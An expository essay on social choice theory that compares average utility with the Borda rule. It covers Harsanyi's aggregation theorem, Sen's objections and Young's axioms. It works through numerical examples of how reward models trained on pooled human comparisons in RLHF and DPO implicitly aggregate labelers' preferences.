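# Average utility and the Borda rule as ways of aggregating human preferences

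## Utilities, rankings and pooled comparisons

Average utility and the Borda rule are two ways of turning many people's preferences into one ranking. Average utility ranks options by the mean of numbers representing how good each option is for each person, so people who care a lot affect the result more than people who hardly care. The Borda rule uses only each person's order of preference, and an option does well when people often prefer it to the others. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, proposed the rule in 1770 for electing candidates. Both methods belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

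The choice between them now also matters for the training of AI language models. Developers ask people, known as labelers, which of two responses to a prompt is better, and train one model on everybody's answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when labelers disagree, fitting a model to their answers is preference aggregation as well as statistical estimation, and that it settles their conflicts by some rule, whether or not anybody chose that rule. In voting terms, the labelers are the voters and the responses are the options, which voting theorists call alternatives or candidates.

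### Utility and rank

A utility is a number for how good an option is for one person. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reviews the classical construction, in which a person can compare any two options and the comparisons are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A utility function is then any assignment of numbers that gives the better option the higher number. Under this definition, only the order of the numbers matters, so the utilities 10, 3, 2 and the utilities 3, 2, 1 for the same three options describe the same preferences.

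Information of that sort is ordinal, meaning that it shows only which option is better. Cardinal information also shows how much better. If the numbers 10, 3, 2 are cardinal, the person loses seven units by getting the second option instead of the first, and only one more by getting the third.

Average utility needs cardinal information. It also needs everyone's numbers to sit on a common scale, or the sum has no meaning. Writing $u_i(x)$ for the utility of option $x$ to person $i$, the definition is

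$$\text{AvgUtil}(x) = \mathbb{E}_i\,[u_i(x)],$$

the mean over the population. The utilitarian criterion ranks options by this quantity.

The Borda rule uses only ordinal information. In its usual form, each person ranks all $m$ options, and an option earns $m-1$ points for first place, $m-2$ for second, and so on down to zero for last. With three options, the places earn 2, 1 and 0 points. Any rule that gives fixed points for each place and adds them up is a positional scoring rule. Borda differs from other positional scoring rules, such as plurality voting with its points of 1, 0 and 0, in that its points are equally spaced.

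Work on AI training uses a different-looking definition. The Borda score of an option is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random opponent:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\,[\,p(x \succ y)\,].$$

In this formula, $p(x \succ y)$ is the probability that a random person prefers $x$ to $y$, with a tie counted as one half. $D$ is the comparison distribution, from which the options shown to labelers come. If $D$ is uniform over $m$ options, the score is the plain average of $p(x \succ y)$ over all $m$, including $x$ itself, which contributes one half because it ties with itself.

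The points and the probabilities give the same ranking. Someone who puts $x$ first out of three prefers it to two options and gives it two points, and someone who puts it second prefers it to one option and gives it one point. So the points that $x$ gets from one person are just the number of options that person ranks below it. Summing over people counts all the pairwise wins of $x$, an identity that Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, writes out in full. Under a uniform comparison distribution it follows that

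$$B(x) = \frac{\text{mean points of } x + \tfrac{1}{2}}{m}.$$

Adding a constant and dividing by a positive number cannot change an ordering. But it matters that opponents are drawn uniformly, because if some appear more often than others, the win probabilities give those opponents more weight and the classical points do not.

### One profile, two winners

A profile lists what everyone in a population prefers. The following profile, from a proof in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), has three options and three groups of people.

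| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mean points (2, 1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| **Borda score** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Option a has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, so its average utility is 6. Option b has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, so its average is 2.8. Option c has a utility of 2 for everyone.

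For the Borda scores, suppose each person always chooses the option with the higher utility. Then 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. With one half for the tie of each option against itself,

- $B(a) = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 \approx 0.57$
- $B(b) = (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60$
- $B(c) = (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.33$

The Borda points give the same result. Option a gets two points from 60% of people and none from the rest, for a mean of 1.2. Option b gets two points from 30% and one from the rest, for a mean of 1.3.

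So the utilitarian criterion picks a and the Borda rule picks b. Option a is also the Condorcet winner, which means that a majority prefers it to each other option. The Borda rule ranks b above a, even though 60% of people prefer a to b, because b gains so much in its comparisons with c.

If we lower the 10 in the table to 3.5, nobody's ranking changes, so the Borda scores stay the same. The average utility of a falls to 2.1, below b's 2.8, so the utilitarian criterion now picks b as well. Someone who saw only the rankings could not tell these two populations apart.

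### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method for training a language model on human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. After a model's initial training on text, developers now use RLHF alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). RLHF remains the main tool for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone and style.

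A policy is a model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the model's policy before preference training, usually after some fine-tuning on example answers.

To collect preference data, the model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a labeler marks the better one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with an explanation, and the other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. Few labelers would disagree about that pair, but on other prompts people want different things. The dataset records only which response won, not how much better it was, and the model normally gets no information about who was judging. Differences between people's utilities that the data do not record are called heterogeneity.

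**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a function that gives each response one score. To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that a person judges each option by its utility plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

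The factor β is the sharpness. At β = 1, a person chooses at random between two options of equal utility, picks the better one 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. When β is large, the person almost always picks the better option. β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) keeps utilities between 0 and 1, so β = 1 on the table's 0-to-10 scale corresponds to β = 10 on that paper's scale.

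Noise can change the Borda winner in the three-option profile. The scores in the table are for the noise-free limit, where b wins. If everyone instead answers by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, the Borda scores of a, b and c are roughly 0.60, 0.51 and 0.39, and a comes first under both average utility and Borda. At β = 3 they are 0.57, 0.59 and 0.35, and b again has the highest Borda score.

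To fit the reward model $r$, developers minimise

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $y^+$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. The loss is small when preferred responses have the higher scores. Only differences enter it, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the scores absorb β into their own scale.

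Bradley-Terry is most plausible as a description of one person's choices, but the data come from many people. The reward model has to match a pooled win probability, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines as the average of the labelers' individual choice probabilities. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, the single person whose noisy choices would best explain everyone's answers.

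Suppose, for example, that the dataset compares only a and b, and 60% of the noise-free answers favour a. The best fit has a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. This gap reflects the 60:40 split among people, although it looks like a cardinal measure of how much better a is. It would be the same if the majority had valued a at 3.1 instead of 10.

**Moving the policy.** The last step changes the language model so that it produces responses with high scores while staying near the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Formally, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

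$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and λ sets the price of moving. The restraint has a purpose. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy could drift away from them or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy has a closed form:

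$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Dividing by a small λ magnifies gaps in the scores, so Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors too small to notice in the reward model can become large in the policy. With the gap of 0.41 from the two-option case and λ = 0.1, the odds of a over b grow by a factor of about 58. If the reference policy gave the two responses equal probability, the trained model would produce response a about 98% of the time, although only 60% of the population preferred it.

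*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the closed form to express the score of a response as λ times the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for λ.) The Bradley-Terry loss uses only score differences, so the constant cancels, and developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO takes much less computation but still aggregates preferences. In the idealised setting of Gölz and colleagues, it is equivalent to RLHF.

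Either way, the training produces one ordering of the responses to a prompt, and for the three-option profile that ordering must rank either a above b or b above a. Which ordering should such a system learn, and which does it learn? On the second question, a theorem shows that, under idealised conditions, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons follows the Borda ordering.

Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility across users as a minimal requirement for training. They measure how far a method can fall short by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) adopts the same target for LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models from users' pairwise votes.

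## The case for average utility as the target

Classical utilitarians held that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, but they offered little argument for adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham simply tells his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person. The best-known argument for adding came much later, from the economist Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he showed that if a few conditions on choice under risk hold, a society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. When the population is fixed, the sum and the average give the same ranking.

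### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. It has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good socially. If it is also better for somebody, it is socially better. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

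The axioms require a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, without sudden jumps. They also require independence, which means that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others does not change which of the two is better.

These axioms are enough to produce cardinal utilities. We give a person's best option utility 1 and their worst utility 0. The utility of anything in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble that yields the best option with probability p and the worst otherwise. Economists call these numbers von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so we can add a constant to one person's utilities, or multiply them by a positive constant, and they will still describe the same preferences.

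The theorem's conclusion is that the social ranking follows

$$W(x) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i(x),$$

where $u_i$ is person i's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and $a_i$ is a positive weight.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the main step with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is p, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is q. On the social scale, giving each of them a banana is worth 1, and giving each a coconut is worth 0. How much is it worth to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

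Consider two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple and a half chance of a coconut either way, so she is indifferent. Bob is indifferent for the same reason. By the Pareto principle, the two coin tosses are equally good socially. Writing $W$ for social value, expected utility theory then gives

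$$\tfrac12 W(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 W(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

So the value of the two gains together is the sum of their separate values. If Bob has a coconut whatever happens, the social ranking must follow Ann's, so $W(\text{apple, coconut})$ is $a_A p$, where the weight $a_A$ is the social value of giving Ann a banana while Bob has a coconut. The same argument gives $a_B q$ for Bob's gain, so the total is $a_A p + a_B q$.

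The Pareto principle makes society indifferent between the two coin tosses because each person's own chances are the same in both. An egalitarian would object, because one toss always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the other always leaves one person with a coconut and gives the other person something nicer. Some critics therefore accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain and reject it when they are risky. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected instead to applying the independence axiom to society. If Ann and Bob would benefit equally from a single prize, expected utility theory makes giving it to Ann just as good as tossing a coin for it, although the coin toss looks fairer. A defender can reply that a full description of the outcome should include any unfair treatment. The theorem is also sensitive to people's beliefs. Zuber (2015) extended the setting to a wide class of preferences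 under uncertainty and found that consistent aggregation is impossible unless everyone maximises expected utility with the same probabilities.

The fruit example assumes that Ann's outcome and Bob's can vary separately. They can't if a language model is trained to serve everyone with one policy, since a response that suits Ann goes to Bob too. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's original theorem still holds without the assumption, but the weights may no longer be unique. Language models fit the theorem well in another respect, because a policy is a lottery over responses. If the weights are equal, the theorem implies that policies should be ranked by expected average utility.

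Nothing so far makes them equal. Ann's weight could be twice Bob's and every premise would still hold. To close the gap, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Ann is at level s and Bob at level t, and they swap. Impartiality requires

$$u_A(s) + u_B(t) = u_A(t) + u_B(s)$$

for all levels s and t, where the weights are already built into the utilities. This holds only if the two functions differ by a constant, so one scale serves for both people.

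Harsanyi also derived equal weights by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of taking anybody's place and having their tastes. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks outcomes by the mean of everyone's utilities. But she has to compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry, and the impartiality principle also assumes that well-being levels can be compared between people.

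### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe how someone ranks lotteries. A utilitarian wants to add up welfare, and a number that predicts choices under risk doesn't necessarily measure it.

For example, suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other 0. Total well-being is the same in both outcomes, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal outcome higher. The formula is then a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Everyone can therefore satisfy Harsanyi's premises even if utilitarianism about well-being is false.

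John Weymark added that a person's ranking of lotteries is ordinal, and expected utility is only a convenient way to represent it. If we cube each person's expected utility for every lottery, the lotteries stay in the same order, but social value is no longer a linear function of the new numbers.

Harsanyi replied that Sen's distinction was merely verbal, and Ng (1999) argues that the two kinds of utility are the same apart from the zero point, which makes no difference when the population is fixed. Greaves argues more carefully that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not refer to any one cardinal scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no settled fact about whether one difference in well-being was exactly twice another. If so, there was no independent quantity that Harsanyi failed to capture, and he was entitled to use attitudes to risk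 to make the term precise.

*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) is an attempt to answer Sen within his own framework. It starts with a classical utilitarian who already has welfare numbers for everyone and ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the sum of these numbers. It then assumes that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The ranking of riskless outcomes then has two additive representations, one using the welfare numbers and one using von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If people's preferences are diverse enough, both representations can hold only if each person's welfare number is a linear function of that person's utility. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of the original welfare numbers.

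This answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but Sen can still reject the extension to lotteries, and no such extension exists in the square-root example. Fleurbaey and Mongin also recover only weighted utilitarianism, so equal weights need a separate justification. Harsanyi's theorem is also limited to one fixed profile of individual preferences, but Mongin (1994) had already proved an analogue for rules that must handle every profile.

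Sen's objection has more force against preference training than it had against Harsanyi, because labelers do not usually choose between lotteries. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a utility difference comes from how consistently people choose, which may not reflect their attitude to risk. Harsanyi's theorem supports averaging cardinal utilities based on choices between lotteries, so applying it to a reward model requires assuming that these utilities are linearly related to the ones inferred from comparison data.

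### Finding a common unit

Even if utilities measure welfare, they can only be averaged on a common scale. In the three-option profile of the previous section, the average utilities of a, b and c are 6, 2.8 and 2. In that profile, 30% of people have utilities 0, 3 and 2. Multiplying these utilities by ten changes neither those people's order of preference nor their choices between lotteries. But the averages become 6, 10.9 and 7.4, and a drops from first place to last.

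Adding 100 to one group's utilities raises every option's average by the same amount, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. A utilitarian therefore has to be able to compare units of utility across people, but not zero points. For example, they need to know whether Ann's gain is larger than Bob's loss, but not whether Ann is better off than Bob.

d'Aspremont and Gevers, in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, review how assumptions about measurability and comparability filter the information that a social ranking can use. Comparable units, together with three mild conditions, lead straight to the utilitarian criterion. Suppose that the ranking depends only on utilities, that it treats people alike, that it respects the Pareto principle, and that it does not change when we move each person's zero point separately. Let x give Ann 7 and Bob 2, and let y give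 Ann 4 and Bob 5. Now subtract 4 from all of Ann's utilities and 2 from all of Bob's. Option x gives (3, 0) and option y gives (0, 3). These differ only in who gets the 3, so they are equally good. The same trick works for any two options with equal sums, and by the Pareto principle an option with a larger sum must be better.

Relative utilitarianism, for which Dhillon and Mertens gave axioms in 1999, constructs the common unit by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. It then adds the rescaled utilities. In the three-option profile, their averages are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.30, so option a still wins, and multiplying anyone's original numbers by ten now has no effect. The Borda rule can be seen as a different normalisation, which spaces each person's options evenly.

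The drawback of giving everyone the same range is that someone who barely cares which option is chosen counts as much as someone with a great deal at stake. With only two options, everyone who is not indifferent gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so relative utilitarianism reduces to majority rule.

The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose we add a fourth option to the profile, which 60% of people value at −10 and everyone else values at 0. It is the worst option, or tied for worst, for every person. But it stretches the majority's scale, so their preference for a over b now looks small. The averages of a and b become 0.60 and 0.74, and b wins. This is a serious problem for language models, because the set of possible responses is enormous and somewhat arbitrary. It is less serious if each person has a natural best and worst response that do not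 depend on which responses the developers happened to sample.

Another proposal, which goes back to Francis Edgeworth in the nineteenth century, is to count the smallest improvement a person can notice as one unit for everybody. Ng defends comparisons between people on this basis in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out the awkward consequence that someone with finer perception gains more well-being from the same rise in income, because it contains more noticeable steps. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* takes the middle position that noticeable differences can make comparisons meaningful without being the right basis for them. This distinction also applies to preference data, which get their unit in much the same way.

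### An argument from comparison data

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue for average utility without using lotteries. They divide people into types, each with its own utility function, and look for a function f that takes one utility per type and returns a single score for an option. Different utility functions can fit the same data. Shirali and colleagues require f to put the options in the same order whichever of these we use, since otherwise the data would not settle what the target is. Their Proposition 3.1 shows that f must then be affine, which means a constant plus a weighted sum:

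$$f(u_1, \dots, u_n) = k + \sum_t a_t u_t.$$

In Shirali and colleagues' model, a person of type t prefers x to y with probability $\sigma(u_t(x) - u_t(y))$. Only the difference matters, so we can add any constant $c_t$ to all the utilities of type t without changing any choice probability. So f must order the options the same way after every such shift. They take this to mean that the change in f between two options depends only on the differences in utility between them. A function with this property is additive, and if it is also continuous or monotone, it is affine. They then weight people equally, on the grounds that unequal weights would need a strong justification.

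The result determines how options are ranked, but not the formula for scoring them. The exponential of the average also passes the test, because it ranks options exactly as the average does. The choice among such formulas does not affect which response is best, but it would affect how far training moves a policy.

The proposition rules out two well-known alternatives, max-min and the Nash product. Max-min ranks options by the utility of the worst-off type. The Nash product multiplies the utilities of all types, each raised to the power of that type's population share so that people count equally. It favors balance because one very low utility pulls down the whole product. The table applies both rules to the three-option profile, before and after adding 10 to the utilities of the 40% of people who like option a least.

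| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest utility | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| Nash product | 0 | **2.7** | 2 |
| Average utility | **6** | 2.8 | 2 |
| Lowest utility after the shift | **10** | 3 | 2 |
| Nash product after the shift | **10** | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Average utility after the shift | **10** | 6.8 | 6 |

The shift leaves each person's utility differences between options unchanged, so every comparison has the same probability as before. But the max-min winner changes from c to a, and the Nash winner from b to a. Average utility rises by 4 for every option, so the order stays the same. Comparisons contain no information about who is worst off, so the result of a rule that depends on who is worst off also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

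This is an objection to using max-min with comparison data, not a moral objection to max-min, and better data could remove it. Suppose everyone also compares each response with a fixed baseline, such as a refusal to answer. We can then measure each type's gain over the baseline. These gains do not depend on the zero point, so maximising the smallest gain is a well-defined target. The proposition does not apply to this target because a response's score now depends on the baseline's utility as well as its own. Shirali and colleagues observe that the proposition does not apply to Borda for the same reason: Borda's ordering is also the same for every utility function that fits the data, but it scores a response using the utilities of its opponents. The proposition therefore gives no basis for choosing between average utility and Borda.

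It also assumes we know each type's choice probabilities. Pooled comparisons leave more than the zero points undetermined, and whether anyone can estimate average utility from them is a separate question.

The argument also requires a common unit of utility, which comes from the noise in people's choices. Shirali and colleagues use the same function σ for every type, so if two people each choose their preferred option 73% of the time, their utility differences are equal in the model. A unit of utility therefore corresponds to a certain degree of consistency in choice, whereas for Edgeworth it was a noticeable step.

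This is often reasonable within one person, since people usually make fewer mistakes when one option is much better, but it is doubtful between people. Suppose that half of the population prefers x to y by 3 units, and the other half prefers y to x by 2 units. Average utility favours x. Suppose also that the second group answers more carefully, so that its sharpness is 2 while the first group's is 1. The first group then chooses x about 95% of the time, and the second chooses y about 98% of the time. If we assume that everyone has sharpness 1, we infer differences of 3 and 4 and conclude that y has the higher average, so the second group gains influence by answering more carefully.

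Sharpness could differ for many reasons unrelated to welfare. Stanford's chapter mentions that label quality may fall during long annotation sessions, so tired labelers would look as if they cared less. If we allow each type its own unknown sharpness, we can multiply any type's utilities by a positive constant and still fit the data. The only affine rules whose ordering stays the same under all such rescalings give all the weight to a single type.

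The argument also fails without noise. If people always choose the better option, their choices reveal only how they rank the options, and any increasing transformation of a type's utilities fits those choices equally well. Average utility is then no better determined than max-min. So Proposition 3.1 supports average utility only if people's choices are noisy and the noise reflects strength of preference in the same way for everyone. This is a strong assumption, and developers would need other evidence for it, such as repeated answers from the same labelers or questions about how much a response matters to them.

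### Objections about distribution and preferences

Suppose that 90% of people prefer x to y by 1 unit, and 10% prefer y to x by 10 units. The average difference is 0.1 in favour of y, so a small minority with strong preferences overrules the majority. Utilitarians accept this because each member of the majority loses little, and because under majority rule a tiny benefit to many people could justify any harm to a few. This argument is convincing if the minority's preference really is that strong, for example because a response would seriously mislead people with a particular illness. It is less convincing if the 10 comes from exaggeration or a high sharpness. Relative utilitarianism limits the effect of inflated utilities by capping everyone's range, but the cap also applies to people whose strong preferences are real.

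A high average can hide very bad results for some people. In the three-option profile, a has the highest average utility although it leaves 40% of people with their worst option. John Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose by max-min, whereas Harsanyi's observer chooses by the average. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk spell out a partial answer within Harsanyi's framework. If people are averse to risk in well-being, their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility rises more slowly at higher levels of well-being, so averaging utilities already gives priority to the worse off. Giving them more priority than this requires rejecting one of Harsanyi's premises.

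A developer can also give disadvantaged groups higher weights, which Shirali and colleagues regard as a legitimate policy choice. The result is still affine, so it passes their test. But the weights are set by group and in advance, so they cannot adjust to help whoever does badly under a particular response. Richer comparisons between people solve only part of the problem. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels and differences of utility are comparable, feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

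People also have preferences about other people's lives, which Stanford's chapter calls nosy preferences. Its example is Sen's story of Prude and Lewd, who disagree about who should read a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so respecting both liberty and the Pareto principle produces a cycle.

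Average utility avoids the cycle by overriding somebody's preference. Suppose each person's first, second and third choices have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The average utility is then 1.5 if Prude reads the book, 1 if nobody does, and 0.5 if Lewd does. Under the utilitarian criterion, Prude has to read a book he does not want to read, largely because Lewd would enjoy having him read it.

Counting only what people want for themselves would exclude nosy preferences, but for language models it would exclude too much. Not wanting a stranger to get bomb-building instructions and not wanting a model to disclose someone else's personal data are both nosy preferences in this sense. A better remedy is to decide separately which preferences about others deserve weight, or to protect some individual choices with constraints before averaging. Both require a moral judgement that cannot be derived from average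 utility.

The last doubt is whether preferences are the right thing to aggregate at all. Stanford's chapter describes a smart pantry that infers from someone's snacking that they prefer crisps, when they would like to eat better but give in to whatever is in front of them. A labeler may similarly choose a flattering response that leaves them worse off. Shirali and colleagues go further and suggest that in some cases a person may have no utility function to discover.

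The utilitarian criterion does not depend on preferences. Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem in terms of what is better for each person, which may or may not be what that person wants. But anyone who interprets the criterion this way has to explain why labelers' choices between two responses are good evidence of benefit. They may be good evidence when labelers can judge the result themselves, as with the tone of an email, and poor evidence when the consequences come later, as with medical advice. The Borda rule relies on the same choices, so this doubt is no reason to prefer it to average utility.

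## What the Borda rule optimises, and the case for it

Averaging utilities requires a unit that means the same for everyone. The Borda rule uses one place in a person's ranking as its unit. Everyone ranks the same options, so every ranking has the same number of places, and nobody has to measure how much anyone cares. However, the result depends on which options are included.

### Rank, win rate and percentile

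With $m$ options, each person gives an option $m$ minus its rank in points, so the Borda winner has the best average rank. In the three-option profile, the average ranks of a, b and c are 1.8, 1.7 and 2.5. The win rate against a uniformly drawn opponent gives the same ordering, as the first section showed. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an option's Borda score is also the average, over people, of its percentile within each person's own utilities.

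The proof takes two steps. Suppose first that person $i$ always chooses the option with the higher utility. The probability that this person prefers $x$ to a random opponent is the share of options with a lower utility than $x$, plus half the share with the same utility. Write this as $F_i(u_i(x))$, where $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution function of the person's utilities over the options, with ties counted as one half. The Borda score averages over opponents and people, and the order of averaging does not matter, so

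$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,F_i(u_i(x))\,].$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the ordinary distribution function, which counts ties in full. If nobody is indifferent between any two options, this adds $1/(2m)$ to every score and does not change their order. With three options, the percentiles from top to bottom are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. Option a is ranked first by 60% of people and last by 40%, so its score is 0.57. Option b is ranked first by 30% and second by 70%, so its score is 0.60.

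Average utility has the same form, with $u_i(x)$ in place of $F_i(u_i(x))$. The criteria therefore differ only in that Borda converts each person's utilities into percentiles before averaging them. For the majority in the profile, a is 7 units better than b, and b is 1 unit better than c. After the conversion, both gaps are one third.

Converting utilities to ranks usually shrinks extreme values most. Suppose a person's utilities for the options are roughly normally distributed. An option one standard deviation above their average is at the 84th percentile, one two standard deviations above is at the 98th, and one three above is at the 99.9th. The first standard deviation above the average therefore adds 34 percentile points, and the third adds about 2.

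Borda ignores how strong people's preferences are, which Siththaranjan and colleagues think can be good or bad. They imagine a college admissions chatbot that could tell students about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users have well-off families and would slightly prefer to read about something else, while a minority badly need the information. Borda gives too little weight to that minority. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

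Each person's percentiles average one half, whatever their utilities are, and if nobody is indifferent between options, everyone assigns the same set of percentiles. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten doesn't change their percentiles, so it doesn't change the result. Relative utilitarianism is also unaffected by this rescaling, and it has the same drawback of giving no extra weight to people with a lot at stake. However, adding an option that nobody wants can change its result, whereas under Borda, adding an option that everyone ranks last gives every other option one more point from each person and leaves the result the same.

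If people's answers are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average of $\sigma(\beta(u_i(x)-u_i(y)))$ over opponents $y$ replaces the percentile. This smoothed percentile still levels off for extreme utilities but keeps some information about small gaps. At β = 1, the majority in the profile sometimes choose c over b, which lowers b's smoothed percentile for them from 0.50 to 0.41. This is the main reason a overtakes b in the noisy version of the profile.

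### Young's four axioms

Why rank options by their average percentile at all? The classical defence is axiomatic. Young (1974), in *An axiomatization of Borda's rule*, proved that Borda is the only rule for choosing winners from rankings, for groups of every size, that satisfies four conditions:

1. **Neutrality.** If we rename the options, the winners change names in the same way and nothing else changes.
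2. **Consistency.** If two separate groups have some winners in common, those common winners are exactly the winners for the two groups together.
3. **Faithfulness.** A group of one person chooses that person's favourite.
4. **Cancellation.** If every pair of options splits the group evenly, all the options tie.

Young showed a year later that consistency, together with equal treatment of people and of options, leaves only the positional scoring rules. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, calls consistency very strong for this reason. Cancellation then requires the points to be equally spaced. If one person ranks a above b above c and another has the reverse ranking, every pair is split one to one, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. Borda produces this tie by giving every option two points, but plurality does not, because it gives a and c one point each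 and b none.

Consistency also counts against majority rule. Take ten people with the rankings of the three-option profile. Six rank a above b above c, three rank b above c above a, and one ranks c above b above a. Now nine more people arrive. Three of them have each of these rankings:

- a, c, b
- c, b, a
- b, a, c

Among the nine new voters, each option comes first three times, second three times and last three times. If we rename a as c, c as b and b as a, we get the same nine rankings, so a neutral rule that ignores who holds which ranking must produce a three-way tie. By consistency, adding these voters should not change the choice.

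| | Points of a, b, c | Majority between a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Original ten people | 12, 13, 5 | a wins 6 to 4 |
| All nineteen people | 21, 22, 14 | b wins 10 to 9 |

The Borda winner is b both times. But the Condorcet winner changes from a to b, because b also beats c by 12 to 7 in the larger group. So no rule that treats all people alike and all options alike can always choose the Condorcet winner and also satisfy consistency.

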